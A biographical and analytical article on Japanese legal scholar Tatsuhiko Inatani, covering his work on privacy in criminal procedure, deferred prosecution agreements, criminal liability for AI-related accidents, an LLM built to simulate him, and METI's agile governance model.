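# Tatsuhiko Inatani: criminal law scholar and theorist of technology governance

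## Who is Tatsuhiko Inatani?

Tatsuhiko Inatani (稲谷龍彦) is a Japanese legal scholar who began with criminal procedure and corporate crime and now also works on the governance of artificial intelligence. Kyoto University's staff profile *Inatani, Tatsuhiko*, last updated on 28 November 2025, lists Inatani as a professor at the Graduate School of Law. Inatani has also advised the Japanese government since 2019, on subjects including agile governance, a model in which companies and other affected parties help to repeatedly revise rules and the goals behind them as technology and its risks change.

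Accidents are the clearest reason to ask a criminal lawyer about AI. In *AI and Law*, the Keio University legal philosopher Takehiro Oya gives two examples. A fully autonomous car causes an accident, perhaps because it learned from incorrect data. An AI that reads X-rays misses the shadow of a cancer, and the doctor then misses the AI's mistake. Someone is harmed in both cases, but it is hard to name a person who committed a wrong, and Oya asks whether punishing the car or its AI would have any point. Such cases are difficult for criminal law because one of its basic principles is "no punishment without responsibility", as Nishioka (2026) explains in *Criminal Punishment Based on the Principle of Responsibility for One's Actions*. Many scholars take this to mean that punishment should rest solely on the offender's specific conduct. When a car has learned to drive from many examples, there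 may be no single engineer whose conduct accounts for the crash.

Inatani thinks AI raises a deeper problem for the law than accidents. *Coexisting with AI and robots*, Inatani's short statement for the university, traces modern legal thought to nineteenth-century Europe and its ideal of a democracy of autonomous individuals. Because AI and robots both influence people and respond to them, Inatani doubts that the individual whom the law holds responsible was ever as self-contained as the law assumes. Inatani therefore looks to cognitive science, anthropology, economics and contemporary philosophy for a different understanding of human beings on which to base law. This is more a research programme than an argument, and a more conservative lawyer could accept everything about the car and the X-ray and still base law on the autonomous individual. But it explains why Inatani's work on AI covers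 much more than whom to prosecute.

The government's interest also has a practical reason, which is that Japan has no law that comprehensively regulates the development and use of AI, as Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1] Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives* (2026) noted in August 2026. Officials have to work out how far existing statutes and guidelines cover AI, and they commonly start by convening a study group. A ministry invites outside experts (professors, practising lawyers, people from industry) to a series of meetings, with its own officials as the secretariat, and publishes a report at the end. The group cannot make law. The ministry may turn the report into guidelines, or into a bill that the Diet, Japan's parliament, must then pass. It may also do nothing with the report.

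The process can be informal, as Noriaki Izumi, who helped to run a study group on digital transformation for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), described in an interview for Weekly BCN's *千人回峰*. Izumi recalls asking a software engineering professor to chair the group and letting the professor choose its members. Izumi thought the finished report so incomplete that the secretariat considered dropping it. The chair scolded them and insisted that they publish it at once, which they did after removing their own names. Inatani was not on that panel, and one anecdote cannot represent every panel. But it is a reason to read the career below with caution, because a seat on a study group is good evidence that somebody wanted a scholar's advice but much weaker evidence that the government followed it.

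### Education

Kyoto University lists one degree for Inatani, a *hōmu hakushi (senmonshoku)*, the professional law degree that Japanese universities translate as Juris Doctor or J.D. His entry in researchmap, the national researcher directory, dates the degree to March 2008.

Inatani's profile lists only a J.D., which is a professional degree rather than a research doctorate, despite the word "doctor" in its name. Japan opened its graduate law schools in 2004 to train practitioners, and they award the J.D. for coursework, without a research thesis. The degree qualifies its holder to sit the national bar examination, and those who pass must attend the Supreme Court's training institute before they can practise. The profile of one lawyer at the Tokyo firm Atsumi & Sakai shows the usual sequence. He or she earned a bachelor's degree in law from Kyoto in 2017 and a J.D. there in 2019, then attended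 the training institute and was admitted to the bar in 2020. Kyoto lists the research doctorate in law separately, and Kyoto University's *Nagano, Fumihiro*, the profile of a colleague in Inatani's school, includes both degrees.

Besides the Kyoto J.D., Inatani may hold an M.A. from the University of Tokyo, but only the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Tatsuhiko Inatani*, mentions it, without a field or year. The Kyoto profile omits it. The researchmap entry lists two periods of study, April 1999 to March 2005 and April 2005 to March 2008, but names no institution for either. The second is plainly the Kyoto law school. The first lasted six years, exactly the time a four-year bachelor's degree and a two-year master's would take. The three years at law school are a slight hint that Inatani may well have studied something other than law first, because three years is standard for entrants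 new to law, while those who already know the basics can finish in two. The Tokyo M.A. is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

### Posts and teaching

Inatani joined the law school's staff straight after studying there. Kyoto University lists Inatani as an assistant professor from April 2008 to March 2011, an associate professor from April 2011 to February 2021, and a full professor from March 2021. The ranks in *稲谷 龍彦*, Inatani's entry in the national research grant database KAKEN, go back to 2011 and match these. According to KAKEN, the first project Inatani took part in, from 2009 to 2011, was on the law of evidence under Japan's then new lay judge system. The first project Inatani led, from 2012 to 2013, was on criminal procedure in cyberspace.

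Inatani then held visiting posts at the law school of Sciences Po in Paris from September 2013 to August 2014 and in the political science department of the University of Chicago from September 2014 to August 2015. Political science was an unusual department for a specialist in criminal procedure. After returning to Kyoto, Inatani published a book on privacy in criminal procedure in 2017 and a long series of articles on how prosecutors deal with companies.

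In September 2019 Inatani became a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, the AI centre of Japan's national research institute RIKEN. This was Inatani's first formal post in an AI institution, and Kyoto still listed it as current in November 2025. Inatani also held the Tsai Tun Ming chair at National Taiwan University's College of Law from August 2022 to July 2023. The chair's special lecture, in March 2023, was on digital criminal justice and took its subtitle from Gauguin: where do we come from, what are we, where are we going?

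Even so, Inatani mainly teaches criminology, which is easy to confuse with criminal law and criminal procedure. Criminal law defines crimes and their punishments. Criminal procedure governs how the state may investigate, charge and try a suspect. Criminology uses the methods of the social sciences to study why crime happens and what the official response to it achieves. If a self-driving car causes a death, a criminal lawyer will want to know whether an engineer's carelessness amounts to an offence. A specialist in procedure might ask whether the police can seize the car's data, or whether a prosecutor may make a deal with the manufacturer. A criminologist would ask whether punishing the manufacturer makes the next car any safer, or merely teaches companies to keep quiet about faults.

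Inatani treats criminology as a broad subject. Between April 2019 and April 2021, the magazine *Hōgaku Seminar* ran a 24-part series by Inatani on its methods and problems. The series covered sociological, biological, economic and psychological methods, then virtue ethics, risk, feminist criminology and corporate crime. The next-to-last instalment was about the role of criminal sanctions in Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future society built on systems that join digital and physical space. Inatani's listed courses for the academic year from April 2025 to March 2026 included criminology for undergraduates and graduate students, a seminar on criminological theory, and a law school course on criminal justice and the penal system. Inatani has also been chief examiner of two doctoral theses, one in 2022 on how the law should control prosecutors' discretion in child abuse cases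 and one in 2025 on a feminist reading of Japan's obscenity law.

In November 2025 Inatani belonged to six learned societies, only one of which, the Criminal Law Society of Japan, is for criminal lawyers. The others cover AI, robotics, cognitive psychology, law and psychology, and law and economics. Inatani has been on the boards of two of these, the Japan Law and Economics Association since October 2022 and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence since April 2024. In 2022 Inatani and seven co-authors also wrote a cognitive psychology conference paper on how age affects the tendency to overlook things that seldom appear. This tendency matters when a human driver or doctor is expected to catch an AI's rare mistakes.

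Public research money has supported this mixing of fields. The researchmap entry lists two projects, which together ran from September 2017 to September 2023, in a programme on people and information technology funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). Inatani also joined a round table for the programme's magazine, JST's *デジタルと人文社会科学の新たな関係* ("A new relationship between the digital and the humanities and social sciences"), on how the humanities could contribute to policy.

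### A language model of Inatani

In late 2023, Kyoto's law school, the accounting and consulting group Deloitte Tohmatsu and the policy institute of Atsumi & Sakai began developing an interactive AI that behaves like Inatani, which they called a digital human. The partners wanted to study the uses and risks of a system that learns one person's books and ways of thinking. The announcement by the Center for Interdisciplinary Studies of Law and Policy, *Kyoto University Graduate School of Law, Deloitte Tohmatsu, and Atsumi & Sakai*, lists the intended uses as teaching students, training young professionals and legal consultation. The newspaper Nikkei covered the project on 30 November 2023, according to Atsumi & Sakai's *Joint research and development of interactive AI* (2023).

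The results were presented on 28 May 2025 in a twenty-minute talk at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The paper, *Simulating a specialist using LLM* (Fukushima, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025), lists Inatani as its fourth and last author. Its stated aim is to develop a general method for having a large language model (LLM) act as a particular expert, with Inatani as the test case. LLMs can now take in a great deal of text along with a question, which makes it easy to tell one to act as an expert, but nobody had an established procedure for doing this well.

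Fukushima and colleagues wrote a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) from Inatani's publications and from comments by people who know Inatani. They then compared the model's answers to questions with Inatani's own. On items from a general social survey about attitudes and ways of life, the model matched Inatani about 60% of the time. Its scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) correlated only weakly with Inatani's self-assessment but strongly with acquaintances' ratings of Inatani.

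The 60% is hard to interpret on its own. If half the items had two possible answers and half had five, blind guessing would score 35%, and a model that always picked the most popular answer in Japan would score higher. Comparing the result with that of a prompt that merely described a law professor in Kyoto would show how much the publications and comments added. The highest score to expect also matters, since people who take the same survey twice do not always give the same answers.

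The personality result is the more interesting of the two, and it has at least three possible explanations. Perhaps acquaintances see Inatani more accurately than he sees himself, and the model picked up on what they see. Fukushima and colleagues take the gap between self-assessment and outside assessment seriously as a factor. They also discuss bias in the model's answers, and a general lean towards certain traits could happen to match the acquaintances' view. Finally, the prompt included comments from acquaintances, and the model's answers were then compared with acquaintances' ratings, so some agreement is to be expected. To rule this out, the team would need raters who had no part in writing the prompt. Even then, a study of one professor would provide little evidence about whether the procedure works for other experts.

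In August 2025 Deloitte Tohmatsu published an interview about its vision for AI with Takafumi Ochiai, the law firm's partner on the project. Atsumi & Sakai's *Can a Law Professor be Replaced by AI?* (2025) repeats the interview's title. The survey items and personality scores can't answer that question, because a model might share Inatani's outlook on life but misread a statute, or give sound legal advice in a manner unlike his. For teaching and legal consultation, the quality of the legal reasoning matters most. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada knew of no earlier study or dataset for evaluating LLMs' open-ended legal reasoning in Japanese, so for *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) they built a dataset around the exam's writing task. A comparable test of the digital Inatani would give the model and the professor the same unfamiliar cases, and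 have other lawyers mark both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

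## How did research on criminal procedure and corporate crime lead to AI?

Inatani came to AI from research on police surveillance and corporate crime. Work on the three subjects overlapped. Under 2017, Kyoto University lists a chapter on technology and criminal regulation, a book on privacy, and the first articles in a series on corporate crime. In all three areas, Inatani treats criminal justice as a system that people design for a purpose and can redesign when it works badly. In the research on AI, Inatani also raises doubts about the individual whom that system blames.

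### Privacy in criminal investigations

Between April 2011 and September 2013, Inatani published an eight-part series on privacy in criminal procedure in Kyoto's law review. A summary, *Protection of Privacy in Criminal Procedure* (Inatani, 2014), followed, and the book came out in December 2017. Inatani begins the book by predicting that as people leave ever more digital records of their daily lives, the police will inevitably turn to methods that monitor people and analyse those records, which means somebody has to decide how far the police may go.

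Inatani thinks the Diet should decide how to balance liberty and safety. Matsuda (2018), in *「熟議による適正手続」論について* ("On the theory of 'due process through deliberation'"), sets out Inatani's reasons before criticising them. The Diet has the staff and money to gather and analyse a great deal of information, can debate for as long as it needs, and can carry out its conclusions through statutes and budgets, whereas a judge sees one case at a time and has to decide it. Inatani also thinks citizens can reasonably disagree about this balance, so the choice calls for public deliberation.

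The constitutional basis is Article 31, under which the state may impose criminal penalties only through a procedure established by law. Scholars and courts have usually read this as a guarantee to the person facing punishment, who must at least hear the accusation and have a chance to answer it. Inatani applies it to the whole system, and defines due process as the procedure that makes criminal justice work best for a healthy democracy whose citizens hold different values. The strong dominate the weak when crimes go unpunished, and the government does so when officials use the power to punish for their own ends. In both cases, people who cannot protect themselves lose their political voice.

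This leads Inatani to a cost-benefit test for each new power. Under this test, the Diet should grant the power if its expected social benefit exceeds its expected cost, which includes the probability of abuse multiplied by the harm abuse would do. The benefits of solving a murder, for example, include the murderer's rehabilitation, the deterrence of later murders and the freedom neighbours regain once the area is safe. Inatani wants separate controls on how the police collect, store and use information, and wants lawmakers to improve them gradually as technology changes.

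Matsuda objects that this turns a right into a policy goal. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the state could not confiscate property from someone other than the defendant without telling the owner and hearing their side. The owner surely has that right whether or not such hearings benefit society on balance. Matsuda agrees that anyone designing a justice system with limited resources must weigh costs and benefits, but thinks this weighing should happen within the limits the constitution sets and cannot also define them.

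Matsuda's objection is strong, but a hearing is of little use to someone whose movements the police record but whom they never charge, and Inatani's theory covers that person. The theory's account of deliberation is weaker. Inatani denies that a procedure has democratic legitimacy if nobody really deliberated over it, yet, as Matsuda points out, says almost nothing about how deliberation relates to majority voting. If the Diet passed a surveillance law after an afternoon's debate, Inatani would presumably call this a failure, but it is unclear who could correct it apart from judges, whom Inatani considers worse placed to decide.

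In March 2017, nine months before the book appeared, the Supreme Court ruled on police attaching GPS trackers to vehicles. According to a column in Nippon Hyoronsha's textbook *刑事訴訟法* (2022) ("Criminal Procedure"), the court accepted that tracking helps the police catch gangs who travel widely by car. But it held that tracking was a compulsory measure of a kind that existing law did not provide for, so the police could not use it until the Diet legislated.

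Even under a new statute, warrants would suit GPS tracking badly. A judge who issues a search warrant can specify the place and the things to look for, but can't specify in advance what a tracker will record. That depends on where the car goes, and much of the data may have nothing to do with the crime. Officers also normally show a warrant to the person concerned, but a suspect who knows about the tracker will use another car. Legislators would therefore have to find other safeguards, such as a deadline for deleting the data or a duty to tell the suspect afterwards.

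Inatani discussed the judgment with four other scholars in the law journal *Hōritsu Jihō* in January 2018. He also discussed it in an article of his own about optimising criminal justice with information technology and big data. The court's ruling was consistent with the book's position that the decision belonged to the Diet, but the court did not need the book's theory to reach that conclusion, since Japanese law already required a statutory basis for compulsory measures. The problem with warrants is better evidence for Inatani, because it shows that an old safeguard can fail when the technology changes.

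Inatani continued to use the idea of gradual improvement after his work on privacy. Matsuda (2023), in *刑事訴訟法の「動態性」について* ("On the 'dynamism' of criminal procedure law"), quotes a later chapter in which Inatani describes law as endless trial and error that proceeds through "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Matsuda has no particular objection if this only means that lawyers keep reinterpreting and amending the law. Inatani later applied much the same idea to technology as a whole, calling it agile governance.

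### Corporate crime

Inatani's other long series, in seven parts from January 2017 to December 2020, is about how prosecutors make deals with companies. It focuses on the American deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) and the closely related non-prosecution agreement. The sixth part alone is 57 pages long.

A US DPA usually begins with an internal investigation. A company that suspects its employees of paying bribes, for example, hires an outside law firm to investigate. If it decides to cooperate, it gives prosecutors documents and tells them which employees were involved. Once the two sides have negotiated an agreement, the prosecutors file a criminal charge in court and ask the judge to suspend the speedy-trial deadline. The company accepts a written statement of facts, pays a penalty and promises to reform its internal controls. Sometimes it must also pay for an independent monitor.

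The agreement often runs for about three years. If the company keeps its promises, the prosecutors drop the charge and the company avoids conviction. If it breaks them, the prosecutors can take the company to trial and use its own admissions against it. A non-prosecution agreement has similar terms, but the prosecutors file no charge.

Companies have several reasons to cooperate, and even to report a crime that nobody else has noticed. Under US federal law, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs if they intend, at least partly, to benefit the company, so a good defence is hard to find. A conviction can also do more harm than the fine, because the company may be barred from government contracts or lose a licence it needs. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed around the time of its conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court reversed the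 conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

In November 2017, the US Justice Department announced a policy under which a company that reported its own foreign bribery, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could normally expect to avoid prosecution. Suppose a company expects to lose $20 million if it reports a bribe and $100 million if the authorities find out first. Reporting is cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. The US raises that chance by paying some whistleblowers a share of the penalties. But a company that has hidden its crime well enough to keep the chance below 20% still expects to lose less by staying quiet.

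Japan has no DPAs of this kind, but since June 2018 its prosecutors have been able to offer suspects leniency for certain crimes in return for help prosecuting someone else. In the first case, Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems avoided prosecution by cooperating against its own former executives over a bribe in Thailand. The deal helped prosecutors find individuals to blame, but a DPA would also have formally required the company to reform itself.

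That difference matters to Inatani, who gave the series the subtitle "The Impact of DPA/NPA on the Modern Criminal Justice". The grant behind much of this work, which ran from April 2016 to March 2020, was for research on reforming the structure of companies through criminal justice. A traditional trial determines who deserves blame for a past wrong, whereas a DPA uses the threat of trial to obtain information and change how an organisation behaves. Inatani's final report to JST (2023), *マルチ・スピーシーズ社会における法的責任分配原理* ("Principles for distributing legal liability in multi-species societies"), explicitly criticises the traditional approach. Modern law, Inatani writes, looks for a single line of causation leading to a particular responsible party, and aims mainly at the responsibility of individuals.

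There are good reasons to keep blame at the centre. DPAs give prosecutors a great deal of power, because they can demand reforms from a company that no court has convicted, and American judges have little say over the terms. In Britain, which introduced DPAs in 2014, a judge must find that the terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Inatani co-wrote an article in December 2016 on what the British model meant for Japanese companies. A DPA may also let a company use its shareholders' money to avoid conviction while the managers responsible keep their jobs. But focusing on blame doesn't help with a harm that resulted from how an organisation worked, where no one employee's conduct was bad enough to convict.

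The KAKEN record of the corporate crime grant shows Inatani's move to AI. The grant funded a 2018 talk called "Regulating AI Industry through Prosecution" and a 2019 talk on whether Japan needs deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). Its keywords include cognitive science and "psychological agency", a person's sense of being the one who acts. In August 2020 Inatani connected the two subjects in slides for METI, *共同規制枠組の実効化に向けた法的責任制度のリ・デザイン* (2020) ("Redesigning legal liability to make co-regulation effective"). Regulators know less about new technology than the companies that make it, so Inatani wanted companies to share in regulating it, but warned that they might use this role for private gain. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in AI it is developing is in much the same position as one that discovers a bribe.

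### The challenge to the autonomous individual

The 2017 chapter on technology applies the idea of "moralizing technology" to criminal regulation. The phrase is best known from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technologies shape how people perceive the world and act in it, so designers make moral choices whether they mean to or not. In a simple example made famous by the French sociologist Bruno Latour, drivers slow down for a speed bump to protect their cars, even if they don't care about the speed limit. Inatani returned to the subject in a chapter for a 2022 Springer book, *"Moralizing Technology" and Criminal Law Theory*.

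AI makes the same problem harder for criminal lawyers, as Inatani explained in a conversation with a philosopher and an engineer in JST's *人とAIが共進化する未来へ* ("Towards a future in which people and AI evolve together"), from about 2018. Modern criminal law presupposes that people have free will and control the objects around them, so if a danger becomes real, whoever could have controlled it should answer for it. But no one can completely control a system that keeps learning. Inatani added that neuroscience suggests people are always influenced by their surroundings, which casts doubt on free will.

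Takako Yoshida, the engineer in the conversation, gave the example of someone who wears a robotic device that assists their movements and comes to experience it as part of their own body. After an accident, the wearer may sincerely blame themselves for what the machine did, or blame the machine for their own mistake. Someone watching the two move together can't easily tell whether the wearer is right.

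At the time Inatani belonged to a project on "legal electronic personhood" under the roboticist Minoru Asada, which studied how the law should treat machines with different degrees of autonomy. Inatani then led a separate project on liability from January 2020, according to Inatani and Asada (2021) in *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書*, the annual report of a Robotics Society of Japan committee that Inatani chaired. Much of the later work came from the liability project. Researchmap lists the Springer book among its results, along with a 2020 book on AI and law, in which Inatani's chapter is about criminal responsibility in "post-humanism". Post-humanist thinkers hold that tools, institutions and other people help to make us who we are, and reject the idea of a human subject who stands apart from them.

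The final report presents the central argument as a dilemma. When a person and a machine cause an accident together, modern law must treat the person as either a subject, who acts, or an object, which someone else acts upon. If the user is a subject, the law requires them to resist influences from the machine that they do not notice. If the user is an object, the law requires the designer to predict how the machine will influence every user. Inatani considers both demands impossible. Punishing people who fail to meet them would discourage everyone from building or using the technology. Accepting whatever the technology does to people would be no better, so Inatani wants a liability system that makes society keep examining the relationship between people and technology.

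Some of the project's experiments support part of this. One found that a more reliable machine is harder to supervise because people tend to overlook rare events. The project also compared how people in Britain and Japan assign blame for self-driving car accidents. British respondents blamed a few fairly clear causes, while Japanese respondents also blamed less obvious ones and expressed more blame overall. Inatani takes this as a sign that a system that looks for individual culprits may produce bad results in both countries.

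The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. The pandemic forced the team to replace its planned driving-simulator experiments with online studies, and Inatani acknowledges that they could not build a quantitative model to predict a policy's effects. People in two countries assign blame differently, but that doesn't show that courts should stop looking for responsible individuals, and it might equally be a reason for courts to guard against hindsight.

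The argument from neuroscience is even weaker. Many philosophers think that people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has a prior cause, as long as they can understand reasons and act on them. Some Japanese criminal lawyers already use a modest idea like this. Hirokazu Kawaguchi, for example, describes the free will that criminal responsibility requires as a social concept, a freedom to manage oneself, and does not rule out robots one day having it. This objection does not affect Inatani's dilemma, which depends on what drivers and designers can realistically do, whether or not they have free will.

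### "Legal being" instead of legal personhood

In "Legal Being" (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook on human-robot interaction, Inatani rejects legal personality as the starting point for responding to autonomous machines. Legal personality, which companies already have, would let a robot own property and let a court order it to pay for damage. According to the chapter's abstract, supporters of this idea keep the "humanism" that causes the law's problems. They ask whether a machine is sufficiently like the autonomous human of modern legal theory, although Inatani doubts that humans are like that either.

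The alternative is the concept of a "legal being", together with a legal system that allows the "strategic attribution" of liability. The abstract doesn't define "strategic attribution", but the phrase suggests that lawmakers would place liability where it does the most good, without having to settle what kind of thing a robot is. If a care robot injures a patient, they would ask who can learn from the accident and prevent the next one, rather than whether the robot resembles a person.

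This avoids a fruitless debate about what robots are, but it also gives up a useful limit on what the state may do to people. Under the traditional concepts, the state may not punish someone who did nothing wrong, however much good that might do. A system that attributes liability strategically needs some other rule to protect a blameless engineer whose punishment would be a useful example to others. Matsuda's objection to the privacy book applies here too. The danger is small for money damages, since insurers can spread the cost, but much greater for prison.

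### Matsumiya's defence of established concepts

Takaaki Matsumiya, a criminal law professor at Ritsumeikan University, addresses automated driving without a new theory of the human being. Matsumiya (2021), in *自動運転をめぐる刑事法的諸問題* ("Criminal law problems of automated driving"), begins with the purpose of criminal law. Criminal law responds when someone breaks a norm, such as the one against killing, in a way that puts the norm's validity in doubt. It therefore responds to homicides, of which the police recorded 950 in 2019, but not to the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which killed about 20,000 people.

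An AI could therefore deserve punishment only if its conduct could cast doubt on a norm in this way. Matsumiya thinks this would take a machine with desires, which it could learn to put above the law. An AI that always put the law first would behave as the law expects an ordinary person to, so there would be nothing to blame it for. Society would also have to recognise the machine as an equal, with a right to defend itself and property from which to pay a fine. Matsumiya compares this to the manga *Astro Boy*, in which robots with feelings win the right to live as humans do, and sees no realistic prospect of it happening for now. Some scholars propose reprogramming an AI as a punishment, but Matsumiya considers this no different from replacing a defective part.

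An experiment from Inatani's project gives Matsumiya some support. Participants played a repeated game for money against a person, a robot or a computer, and the researchers rigged it so that participants always lost. Participants put more of the blame on a human opponent than on either machine, and whether the machine looked like a robot made no difference. Inatani's report suggests that they did not expect machines to behave morally by giving way. If so, they would not see a selfish machine as breaking a norm. But a small game is weak evidence of how people would assign blame for a fatal crash, and expectations may change as machines become more capable.

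Matsumiya applies ordinary negligence to the people involved. A manufacturer's staff may be liable if they carelessly miss a defect, or if they fail to recall a product after accident reports have accumulated. Japanese courts have convicted on such grounds, after a wheel came off a Mitsubishi vehicle and killed someone. This partly answers Inatani's dilemma, because a designer who could not have foreseen how a car would influence its driver has not been negligent.

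Drivers of cars with level 3 automation are a harder case. The system drives under certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. Japan's police agency accepted in a 2018 report that it would be difficult to find negligence in a driver who was ready to take over at once and still had an accident during the handover. In 2019, however, the Diet allowed people in such cars to use their phones, provided that they could take control immediately. As Matsumiya points out, though, a driver who is absorbed in a phone and reacts too late has no excuse. Inatani's criticism is convincing here, because the law lets drivers look away and then holds them responsible for a lapse of attention that the automation encourages.

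Matsumiya's and Inatani's views on what should happen after an accident are closer than their theories suggest. The causes of a self-driving car accident may be entirely new, and investigators need the people involved to explain what happened. But Japan's constitution protects the right to silence, so the state cannot force people to talk while they face prosecution. Matsumiya would therefore separate accident investigations from criminal cases and have insurance compensate the victims. Inatani also wants information from those who know most about the accident, but the DPA research suggests using the threat of prosecution to give the company a reason to talk.

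## What has Inatani done on government panels, and what is agile governance?

Inatani's work for the government began in August 2019 on METI's Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0, according to Kyoto University. The group produced the Japanese government's version of agile governance. Its first report listed 13 members, a mix of professors, practising lawyers and people from technology and finance companies, with the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa as chair. By September 2022, more than 30 members were attending.

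The group considered how to govern the cyber-physical systems that Society 5.0 would depend on. In these systems, software, often AI, senses and acts on the physical world. In *刑事法 ver. 2.0* ("Criminal Law ver. 2.0"), slides for a Cabinet Office group on regulatory reform, Inatani (2021) described a "butterfly effect" in which a change in one component of interconnected systems can affect the whole in unforeseen ways. Criminals also gain new targets once drones and power stations are online. Inatani wanted to combine law with system design. Legislators would make cybercrime easier to detect and prosecute, while sanctions and shared regulation would give companies a reason to pay for better security.

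The group published three reports. The first (July 2020) covered rule-making, compliance, monitoring and enforcement, and what governments, companies and individuals could each contribute. The second introduced agile governance as a design for reform across society (METI, 2021). The third (August 2022) used real cases to explain the process and discussed how to give companies and citizens a reason to take part.

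Kyoto University lists Inatani as an author of all three reports, but officials did much of the work. At the January 2022 meeting, the METI official Hiroki Habuka presented the draft of the third report and promised changes in reply to members' comments, according to METI's minutes, *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 16回 議事録* (2022). The minutes name presenters but rarely those who spoke in the discussion, so Inatani's own views are clearest in slides from August 2020 and in presentations to the group in November 2021 and September 2022.

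### How agile governance works

Inatani calls the traditional model waterfall governance, after a way of writing software in which engineers finish each stage before starting the next. Central government sets detailed rules in advance, and everyone else follows them. Habuka says in archive.tw's *Hiroki Habuka* that this model assumes a society simple and predictable enough for one body to prescribe the right rules.

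The European Union's AI Act shows how quickly rules can become outdated. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models before adopting the act in 2024. The traditional process did adapt, but it took three years, and the technology kept changing during that time.

Agile governance is a cycle. Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI that reads X-rays. The hospital and the AI's maker first assess their surroundings, including unknowns such as whether doctors will look less carefully with the AI's help. They then set goals, perhaps to find more cancers early without sending more healthy people for biopsies. Next they design a system to meet those goals, including the software, staff training, contracts and a procedure for reporting mistakes. Then they run the system and collect feedback from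 doctors and patients.

What they do next depends on what went wrong. If doctors are missing the AI's mistakes, the hospital could have a second doctor read some of the images, which would change the system but not the goals. But if the AI finds many tiny tumours that would never have harmed anyone, finding more cancers was a poor goal, and the hospital has to revise it. The METI study group's diagram of the process, which its members called "the snail", has one loop for improving the system and a larger one that goes back to the surroundings and the goals.

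Many companies already use a plan-do-check-act (PDCA) cycle, in which they plan a change, try it, check the results and act on them. Agile governance also makes the goals themselves part of the cycle and gives outsiders a say in them. At an October 2021 round table with Inatani, Habuka and the constitutional lawyer George Shishido, Audrey Tang, the Taiwanese minister then responsible for digital policy, said that an organisation which only iterates internally has "a normal PDCA cycle", because nobody outside checks its goals (SayIt transcript, 2021). In the hospital's case, patients would help decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

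The hospital, the AI's maker and the health ministry would each run their own cycle, and these cycles could easily clash. For example, the maker may want to update its software every month, while the ministry insists on approving each version. The study group called the task of fitting such cycles together "governance of governance". METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022), a summary of the three reports, places this task straight after setting goals and before designing any particular system.

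This is the least developed part of the model. Members pointed out in January 2022 that nobody controls a whole network of connected systems, so its participants have to cooperate as equals. They wanted incentives that would make it hard for anyone to profit without cooperating. But if the government creates those incentives, it keeps much of the central control that agile governance is meant to replace. One member also warned that companies that help write the rules may come to treat them as their own property.

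Inatani has since presented the model to readers abroad in "Agile Governance: Japanese Approach to Governing Cyber-Physical Systems", a chapter in *The De Gruyter Handbook on Law and Digital Technologies*, published in August 2025. The description "Japanese approach" fits the study group's version, although the World Economic Forum used the phrase "agile governance" before METI did.

### The risk of self-supervision

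The main objection to agile governance is that companies would be supervising themselves, and the maker of the X-ray AI has the most to lose by revealing its faults. In his August 2020 slides, Inatani warns of the pursuit of private gain, moral hazard (taking more risks because others will bear the cost), and regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate.

In the same slides, Inatani nevertheless gives companies a large role. Inatani describes them as a kind of "law enforcement agency" and a new "hub" of democracy, which would consult users and potential victims and then build public values into their products. This fits awkwardly with the book on privacy, in which Inatani left the balance between liberty and safety to the Diet because it could deliberate on behalf of everyone. A company, by contrast, can choose whom to consult. A member of the study group remarked in January 2022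 that it is very hard to say who represents consumers when their values differ so much.

Inatani answers the objection by arguing that the government must redesign liability and sanctions together with the rules. If the government shares regulation with companies but leaves liability law unchanged, Inatani expects either too much regulation or so little that irresponsible companies gain an advantage over responsible ones. The proposed sanctions form a pyramid, which Inatani adapted from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's work on "responsive regulation". At the bottom, companies comply voluntarily. The less willing a company is to account for what it does, the further up the pyramid it goes, first to financial penalties, then to compulsory reform, and finally to a conviction and the loss of its certification. Prosecutors or another independent body would take part in case the regulator had grown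 too close to the industry, and whistleblowers would receive rewards.

This is a serious answer because a company under such a system would no longer be the only judge of its own conduct. But the system works only if outsiders have a reasonable chance of discovering what the company hides, and if the penalties at the top are severe enough to deter it.

It also needs public support. In November 2021, Inatani told the study group about a separate panel on connected systems, which was comparing negligence with strict liability, and ordinary prosecution with DPAs (METI, *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 15回 議事録*, 2021). One member strongly supported the panel's direction but doubted that it could win democratic consent. Experts in Japan had long discussed a similar system for medical accidents, the member said, but no politician had pushed it through. An unnamed speaker replied that the panel was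 preparing a set of tools and had not yet discussed this question fully. The speaker added that public attitudes to punishment and the justice system influence each other over time. That may be true, but attitudes may take a long time to change.

### From "law enforcement" to "realising value"

Inatani made his fullest case for new sanctions on 28 September 2022, in a presentation on moving from traditional "law enforcement" to a system for "realising value". METI's *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 17 回 議事録* (2022) summarises the presentation. Inatani argued that after each new problem, Japanese officials add more rules in advance but punish violations only lightly. In his account, bad companies therefore carry on much as before, while good companies, which worry about their reputations, obey every new rule and become slower and less competitive.

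Inatani's alternative would rely more on incentives than on penalties for breaking official rules. Companies would be strictly liable to pay for harm, and sometimes collectively responsible for it. The law would specify when they were exempt, and a compensation scheme would support victims. Each company would then have to consider the costs it might impose on others. The system could improve only if companies disclosed what had gone wrong, so Inatani wanted a system of sanctions that rewarded candour, and cited the American deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) as a model.

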